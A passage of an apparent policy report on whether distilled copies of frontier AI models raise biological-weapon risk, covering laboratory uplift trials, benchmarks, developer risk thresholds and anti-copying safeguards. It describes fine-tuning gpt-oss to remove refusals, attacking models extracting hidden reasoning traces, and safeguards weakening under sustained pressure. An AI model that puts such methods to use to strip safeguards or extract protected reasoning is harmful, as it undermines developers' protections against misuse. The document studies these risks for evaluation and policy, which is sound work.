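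The interval makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, which is far above this trial's estimate.

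The estimated ratio for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32, whereas a ratio of 1.42 on each task would give nearly 3 if the gains multiplied. DNA assembly may be part of the reason. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the people with models completed every step except finishing the DNA assembly. People with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Given more than eight weeks, some of them might have completed more of the tasks, and an attacker may have that extra time.

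The models ran without safety classifiers, as a copy would. Hong and colleagues don't say that the models' refusal training had been removed too, but the tasks were harmless, so refusals were unlikely. The trial is therefore fairly close to a test of a copy that has the full ability of a mid-2025 frontier model without its outer safeguards.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker who had to obtain and set up everything would be less likely to succeed. But models might help with that work too, so the trial may have missed some uplift.

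### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Whether a copy of a better model would help a novice much more depends on why these models helped so little. It might if the models gave bad advice, but it would not if text cannot teach manual skill.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also says that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

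Bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a review of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who began the DNA assembly task seemed to have the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 had used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. The 12 successes came from the 29 who had a workable approach, a success rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56.

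If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. The true number could be lower, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory. Bad advice cannot be the whole explanation, because 17 of those 29 still failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published such a trial by early November 2026, when they wrote. The evidence for greater uplift is therefore that the advice has improved, and we don't know how much further novices would get with it.

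### Written tasks

Models help novices far more with biology tasks that need only a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came out in the same month as the laboratory trial and used models of about the same age. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

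Although these models had safeguards, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both dangerous and legitimate uses. For written help at this level, a copy without safeguards would therefore have given them little more than the original models did.

The ratios from the two studies are not directly comparable, because each depends on how many people succeed without a model. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent is fourfold, but when 55 per cent of novices already succeed without a model, as they did in growing cells, even a perfect model could multiply that rate by only 1.8. This limit cannot explain the result for the three central tasks combined, where there was plenty of room for improvement and none appeared.

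Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. The same may have been true in the laboratory trial, where 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this as a reason trials might understate what models can do for people who have had longer to learn. The same author adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the help that people get in practice.

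### Whether information is the obstacle

Many specialists think a lack of information is not what stops most would-be attackers. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Guardian, reports their view that a biological weapon also requires advanced knowledge, specialised equipment and materials that are hard to obtain. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies the expertise of well-equipped organisations and does not replace it. In Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of an analysis in that newspaper, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy says models such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on today's biosecurity risk. He thinks models built specifically for biological research could change this, but a company that distils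 Claude does not get such a model.

Actual cases do little to settle the dispute. Digi24 mentions an alleged plot in India in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look for information about a toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate practical skill as a protection. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, and they say the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with supervision and in weeks without. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They believe the simplest path to misuse needs only the easier skills.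 They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that even high-school students quickly become competent.

Unlike students, however, an attacker might not have a teacher. The laboratory trial is better evidence here because its participants had none. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, and they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Jia and colleagues seem to be right that people can pick up individual skills quickly. Combining those skills is much harder, and learning them quickly doesn't make materials easier to get.

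The more serious reply to the sceptics is that models now help with planning and troubleshooting experiments, which require judgement that takes years to acquire. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But o3 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, and novices who could use it completed the central tasks no more often than the others. A novice may not notice what has gone wrong, or may not be able to describe it well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

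If so, trained scientists may gain more from a model than novices do, even though they need it less. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested this. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

Models can also operate other software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, on specialist biological programs. The agents could choose programs and take the first steps with them, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. This falls far short of designing anything dangerous, and Lee and colleagues call for tests of whether agents can do that. But the disclosed distillation campaigns targeted coding and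 tool use, so a copier who never asked about biology could still end up with a model that is more useful to a biologist.

### Tests that still tell models apart

Trials with people are slow, so most comparisons between models rely on benchmarks, and many of these have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined the problem for RAND in August. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of those taking a test and the difficulty of its questions on the same scale. In the simplest version of the method:

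probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and another an ability of 3. They would answer a question of difficulty −2 correctly 98 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively, so it would hardly separate them. A question of difficulty 2.5 would separate them better, because they would answer it correctly 38 and 62 per cent of the time.

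Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about frontier models. A set of difficult tasks still does, and recent progress has mostly been on those tasks. Researchers believe they also matter most for real-world risk, though this is a theory that the benchmarks cannot prove.

A copy could therefore match its teacher on an older benchmark and still be well behind it on the difficult tasks, where the difference matters. The narrow spread of scores on WMDP, where a programming model came close to the best general one, may be an example. A claim that an open-weight model has caught up in biology means little unless the test included difficult tasks.

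### Which model was copied

A copy's usefulness also depends on how much its teacher knew. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said evaluations had clearly shown that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain" and that it cannot give the same assurance about them.

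Anthropic said only that it can no longer rule out that its current models give such help. It also had mixed reasons for saying so. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. The suggestion that Claude might be able to assist expert biologists flatters the company but also invites regulation.

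If Anthropic is right about its 2025 models, a copy of one would help a sophisticated user little, even if it refused nothing. The Claude models that taught the students in the chemistry experiment belong to that generation or an earlier one. This conclusion doesn't cover novices, because Anthropic had already given its 2025 models safeguards against helping novices recreate known weapons.

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September took place in 2026 and mostly targeted its Opus models, so the copiers may well have learned from models for which Anthropic no longer gives its assurance. Whether a student model becomes dangerous depends on how far its teacher is above the dangerous level, because the student closes only part of the gap between them. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model starts to be of real help to a trained scientist at 6, and that a student starting at 4 closes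 40 per cent of the gap to its teacher. The student would reach 5.2 with a teacher that scores 7, which is below the dangerous level, and 6.4 with a teacher that scores 10, which is above it.

### Who was asking

Anthropic's report describes five biological cases, and none involves the lone novice who features in most discussions of the risk. In one, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many of them were virologists at civilian or military institutions. In another, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a virus. In a third, a reseller's customer had Claude draft a funding application for a state-linked laboratory. The last two involve researchers who worked on toxins in state-supported programmes.

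All were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their work had plausible peaceful purposes, such as preparing for a pandemic or developing painkillers, but the same findings could help someone make a disease or a toxin more dangerous. One researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which might have been an attempt to hide something or ordinary secrecy about unpublished results.

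Even a scientist's honest account of the purpose of their work may not show whether it contributes to a weapon. Anthropic cites a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. It also argues that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, since a skilled user would hide it.

The cases do not show how common such users are, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations and what it found depended partly on where it looked. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That kind of search might miss a novice who wanted to cause harm.

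Some of these scientists would have a use for a less restricted model. The platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A copy of Claude without safeguards would give the platform's customers another alternative, and its value to them would depend on how much better it was than the model they already had.

### How much one more copy adds

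The same comparison applies to an attacker who can download an open-weight model, since RAND has found that removing such a model's refusals is cheap. The copy then adds risk only to the extent that it is better than the unprotected models already available, a difference developers call its marginal risk. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag held in biology, an unprotected copy of the best closed model would be at most about four months ahead of open-weight models. Distillation also takes time and recovers only part of the teacher's ability, so most copies would have a smaller lead.

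On this view, one copy makes little difference. But copying may be the reason the lag is so short. Suppose closed models reach a dangerous level in January and open-weight models reach it in May. Preventing one company from copying might delay open-weight models by only a few weeks, until another company's model arrived. If they would have needed until November without any copying, preventing all of it would have gained six months. The actual gain depends on how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying, and American officials and people familiar with those developers disagree about that.

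The four-month estimate is also for general ability. The lag in biology could be longer, because developers have put more effort into programming and other skills that customers pay for. Even a four-month lead matters at the current pace. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the dangerous level, but less than a year after releasing it, the company said it could no longer give that assurance about its newest models.

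Trials take longer than this to produce results. Four people spent more than a year setting up the trial by Hong and colleagues, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. It argues that a developer that learns of a problem a few months late can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but accepts that this does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last laboratory session. With a lag of four months, open-weight models could have caught up with the models in a trial before its results were published.

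## How developers assess the risk

A developer cannot wait a year for a laboratory trial of each new model, so it bases release decisions on quicker tests. Leading American companies test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, compare the results with a capability threshold, and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model of that ability. The last step assumes that the developer will still control the model after release, which is false for an open-weight model or a copy that another company has trained.

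### From test scores to a decision

Testers need a version without refusals because a model that refuses every question about weapons scores zero however capable it is. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 0 on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After OpenAI trained it further, it did better than the human experts.

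SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards. It got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that the model's biological ability had risen on some benchmarks and fallen on others, with no distinct step up. Eighteen days was long enough to find a weakness in the refusals and check the repair, but far too short for a laboratory trial.

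Most of the tests are written questions. Anthropic has also run planning trials, in which people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic, people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. A similarly designed experiment in 2023, using the models of that time, found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

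Writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 and saw no sign that Claude helped, but the pilot had only eight participants and tested basic procedures. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for a model to improve their results. Steph Guerra of RAND says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the weapon, and release it. Evaluators therefore rely on what she calls "snapshots" of particular steps.

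OpenAI has been looking for tests that today's models find harder. Turner (2026) highlights three in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The first asks a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model cannot have read the answers. The second grades new computational methods for accuracy and novelty. In the third, the evaluator Sequitur Research had the model carry out a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms. OpenAI calls the first two tests exploratory, and the first test's 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability.

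In the last step, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the remaining risks and the strength of the safeguards, and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would not release a model that reached its High threshold until it was confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It might delay such a model, restrict who could use it or switch off some features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

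### The thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating known biological threats, as quoted by Wallace and colleagues. "Counterfactual" uplift is help beyond what the novices could have done anyway. The level above, Critical, is for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human help.

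OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological abilities, and both GPT-6.2 models are at High. OpenAI writes in the card that it is "beginning to prepare" for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. It is working out four scenarios in detail to plan its safeguards, according to passages quoted by thezvi. thezvi doubts that the current models belong at Critical but isn't sure. Two leading experts who examined Astra for the release found it weak overall at coming up with threats.

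OpenAI no longer reserves its High rating for a single flagship model. According to its card for the July 2026 GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI treated all three models as High in biology and chemistry. Someone copying a model's abilities can therefore choose among several models that OpenAI thinks may be able to help a novice.

Anthropic's best-known decision of this kind came in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called ASL-3. It had not shown that Opus 4 could help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic now has two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In September 2026, it said it could no longer give an assurance about its current models. That statement was about sophisticated users, whose work is closer to CB-2 than to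 CB-1.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when its help to people with low to medium resources is expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. OpenAI and Anthropic define their lower thresholds mainly by how little the user knows, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the user's resources and the size of the harm. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's.

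None of these definitions contains a number, so somebody has to decide which test scores count as "meaningful". In its review of the gpt-oss study, METR (2025) asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them.

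The lack of published criteria makes changes to a model's risk rating hard to assess. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Lowering a rating is reasonable if better evidence shows that a model helps less than its developer feared, but without the criteria outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

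A developer may, as a precaution, treat a model as High or apply stricter protections because it cannot rule out a danger. Doing so does not show that the model gives a novice real help, so the label does not show that a copy would be dangerous, even if the copy is as capable as its teacher.

### Whether the assessment covers copies

A threshold describes what a model can do, so a copy could reach it as well as an original. But a company's framework commits only that company. If another company owned a model distilled from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that model reached OpenAI's High level, the owner would have no obligations under OpenAI's framework. It would be up to the owner to test the model against its own threshold, if it had one.

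A developer can count copying among the ways its own release might lead to harm. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so in its public explanation of biological risk. In June, OpenAI described two routes to harm, misuse of its products and theft ("exfiltration of high-risk model weights"). It did not mention distillation, and came closest when it remarked that "not all organizations will take the same precautions". In September, Anthropic wrote about people using Claude to plan or build a weapon. It acknowledged that help for non-experts was "far from the only scenario", but it did not mention copies either.

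OpenAI's safety documents have since begun to mention distillation. The highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, include the sentence "We strengthened our protections against unauthorized distillation". According to the card, the safeguards are meant to address "deliberate misuse by malicious actors" and unauthorised actions by the models themselves. A company that copies Claude or GPT to build a better programming assistant fits neither description well. Any harm would come later and from someone else, who may never have used the original model. Neither passage presents copying as a route to a biological or chemical attack, and OpenAI could have strengthened its protections for commercial reasons alone.

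Anthropic makes the link more directly in its September 2026 report on misuse, where it claims that Claude's safeguards do not transfer and treats a distilled model as a possible source of help with biological weapons. However, the report covers what people did with Claude after its release, rather than the decision about whether to release it.

Leaving copies out of a risk assessment could considerably distort a release decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would cause 100 units of expected harm without safeguards and 1 unit with them. Another company then makes an unprotected copy that is a tenth as harmful as the unprotected original, which adds 10 units and brings the total to 11. Doubling the strength of the developer's safeguards would halve the expected harm from its own service, but would reduce the total only to 10.5.

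Copies might also make the original easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and that these weaknesses are harder to find when the closed model's owner is watching. A copy that closely imitates the original would presumably be more useful for this than an unrelated model.

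A developer can make and test its own copy of a model before anyone else copies it. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained student models on a safeguarded Claude model's permitted answers and measured how much dangerous ability they gained. A developer could do the same with each new model before release to estimate how much a competent copier could gain, which the calculation above lacks. Anthropic's unpublished research on distilled models suggests that the company already has the means to do this.

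### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An open release raises a similar problem, because the developer has to judge a model that other people will alter. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the fullest public attempt to do this before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier open-weight developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one, so they tried to find out how dangerous a modified version could become.

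OpenAI trained the larger of its two gpt-oss models further to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as it could in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability.

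They then compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker might get out of a closed model. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
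| Finding mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the altered gpt-oss was too. They also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. Without web access, the unaltered model was matched or nearly matched by at least one other open-weight model on most of the tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

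The finding that the altered gpt-oss was less capable than o3 is only somewhat reassuring. METR notes that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was finding mistakes in published procedures. The altered gpt-oss also fell short of the experts there, so much of the case for calling it safe rested on that one skill. On the external tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the altered model was about as good as o3. OpenAI's threshold also covers chemistry, but every test in the table is about biology.

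The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. OpenAI did not give DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models the same extra training, so it compared its own model at its most dangerous with theirs as released. With the same training, the others would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss's lead would have been even smaller.

The study also suggests that filtering training data may not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI had reduced several sets of biology-related data in gpt-oss's original training by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this result with other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about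 biological risks. They suspect that how well filtering works depends on the details of how it is done.

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table adds up to eight. Four of the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt called for further tests. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations fully met and the sixth, on clear criteria for High, only partly met. One change directly affected the results. An earlier version of the test on published procedures had overstated the models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on every model.

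METR's review was real outside scrutiny, but within narrow limits. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

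Two of the study's limits matter particularly for copying. First, METR mentions that the assumed attacker did not include, for example, a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then published the result for others to build on. A large AI developer that used gpt-oss as a student would also have far more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Second, OpenAI measured how far gpt-oss could be pushed with the methods and models of mid-2025, but anyone with its weights can train it on the answers of a model that appears years later. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that students gain more from better teachers, so the worst case for an open-weight model can get worse after its release even if the original developer does nothing.

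### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than it had for its closed models. Wallace and colleagues explain that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release, so what matters most is how much it adds to what people can already do. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, releasing another does little harm, and the benefits may be considerable.

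CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that they make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Hugging Face had used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers that month, after the safeguards of closed models blocked the work. The argument about defence is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can repair its software within days of finding a flaw, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

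Judging each model by its marginal risk can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over many small steps. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. The seventh release scores 61 and is dangerous, yet every developer can truthfully say that its model added little risk beyond what was already available.

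Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. In the example, a fixed limit of 60 would allow six releases and stop the seventh. They add that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach the High level, and safe releases would then need new methods.

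A fixed limit works only if every capable developer keeps to it, so it is most valuable before anyone has crossed it. If one developer publishes the model that scores 61, the next can correctly argue that withholding its own model at 62 would protect almost nobody. This is the best defence of the marginal test, and it is hard to fault for a single decision. But if the whole industry adopts the test, it sets no upper limit on the scores of released models, because each developer takes the others' releases as given.

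Copying weakens the marginal test further because it can raise the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, three of the companies that American agencies accuse of distilling American models. If the accusation is right, some of those models' abilities may have come from closed American models, perhaps OpenAI's own. The copied abilities would then have made gpt-oss look like a smaller step and supported the argument that another open release did little harm. OpenAI's threshold for High has the same weakness if "counterfactual" includes other AI models, because once novices can get help from an unprotected copy, a new model adds less to what they can already do.

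Open-weight models may already be at or near the absolute level of capability that developers consider dangerous. In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first released model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about four months. By any of these estimates, open-weight models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent in general ability by the summer of 2026, though perhaps not in biology. But RAND's team tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models, so a developer can no longer assume that an open release is far below the danger level.

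### What other developers test and publish

Few developers have followed OpenAI in deliberately training a model for harm and then testing it before release. In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls these tests necessary for a worst-case assessment but "currently uncommon in practice".

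RAND researchers Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They checked each family against four standards for "proportional evaluation". Under these standards, developers should fit their tests to the risks peculiar to open weights, because the usual tests are designed for closed models. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

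Casper, who also worked on the review, describes those risks in his paper with O'Brien. They stem from the developer losing control over a model once its weights are public. An evaluation that ignores this covers the model only as its most careful users would run it. The one model family that met every standard may well be gpt-oss, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer that had reported such training before a release.

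The count shows how developers evaluate their models, not how dangerous the models are. A family that fails all four standards may be harmless because its models are too weak to help anyone with a weapon, and a model that meets all four can still be dangerous. The three publications are also not fully independent, because Casper contributed to the first and third, and the Singapore document cites both. Their findings do agree with a separate count by SemiAnalysis, which found very few published safety tests among Chinese releases.

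Some developers have compared their models with those already available, but have not gone as far as OpenAI. The preparedness report for CWM, an open-weight programming model, compares it with other open-weight models, which scored higher on biology and chemistry questions. This is useful evidence that CWM adds little to what people can already download, but multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of what the model could do after further training.

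Government testing does not fill the gap. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. CAISI tests some Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, but only after their release, when the results can warn users but can no longer affect the decision to release. If MacCarthy is right, the review covers only closed models, which their developers can still correct after release.

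Chinese developers have published very little about biology and chemistry in particular. In one of the few public references to such work, Moonshot told Mindgard that its Kimi models had refused most dangerous requests in internal tests, but it gave no figures. Wallace and colleagues criticise refusal rates because they describe only the unaltered model. Google and Meta had also reported this kind of result for their open-weight models in 2024.

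The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in November that Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI had released the weights of models (GLM-4.6, the Qwen3 family and Grok 1) without any safeguards designed to withstand tampering. The developer of such a model would need to know what it can do once it no longer refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic begin their risk assessments with this question.

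DeepSeek recently said it may withhold the weights of its most capable models if it cannot document a margin of safety. To do so, it would have to choose a level of ability it considers dangerous, test an altered version of its model and show how far below that level that version falls. If it published the result, outsiders could see for the first time how a leading Chinese developer measures biological and chemical risk.

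Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, even when they publish a great deal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes an attempt to change this by Gray Swan, an AI safety company that began publishing its own comparison of leading models in December 2026. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The company says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has developed new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open-weight models are among those it ranks.

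## What is done to keep the safeguards in place

A risk assessment can show a developer how dangerous a copy of its model would be, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one. Developers therefore try to make their models harder to copy, and they limit what the models will say about biology and chemistry. A developer that publishes its weights can also try to build in protections that are hard to remove. Governments and DNA manufacturers can make an attack more difficult whichever model the attacker uses. None of this obliges a company that copies a model to add safeguards, so the original developer can't control whether the copy has them.

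### Making a model harder to copy

The argument about copied models assumes that dangerous ability carries over. Less of it should carry over if the copier gets fewer or less informative outputs from the original. OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning traces.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a test in which AI models tried to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning, adapting their attempts to the replies. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the results combine six attacking models, none of which had access to the internals of the model it attacked. Asianet Newsable gives the success rates for two kinds of attack.

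| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 25-fold |

OpenAI chose the attackers, ran the tests and counted the successes, and no outsider seems to have repeated the tests. A person with more time or a new idea might do better than these six models. An earlier round of attacks provides a little independent evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July, but could not repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. Developers can evidently close a gap once someone reports it, but it is not known how many gaps remain.

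According to OKdiario, OpenAI achieved the reduction by training the newer models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and by running classifiers on requests, answers and whatever the model passes to other software. OpenAI also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Software developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons lose the reasoning too, and customers who cannot see the full reasoning have less to go on when checking an answer.

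Even at a low success rate, a copier that can keep trying will get some traces. The researchers in Shanghai who trained one of Alibaba's models on OpenAI's o1 used only about 5,000 answers. If OpenAI's rates applied to each request, someone who wanted 5,000 traces from current requests would have needed about 22,000 requests to GPT-6 Astra and would need about 556,000 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest campaigns Anthropic has described were far bigger than that. But half a million attempts are much easier to notice than 22,000, so the protection depends partly on how quickly OpenAI finds and closes the accounts.

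None of these figures measures how much ability still reaches a copy. OpenAI counted how often an attacker recovered hidden reasoning, but did not train a student on what the attacker could still collect. A student can learn from what every customer sees, and in OpenAI's experiment on hacking, students limited to this material sometimes finished ahead. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the main teacher had no hidden reasoning to extract, yet students gained a good deal from its answers.

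OpenAI could measure the effect of its new safeguards by comparing two otherwise identical student models, one trained on everything a copier could collect from GPT-6.2 Astra under the old safeguards and the other on everything a copier could collect under the new ones. It has not published such a comparison.

### Finding the copiers

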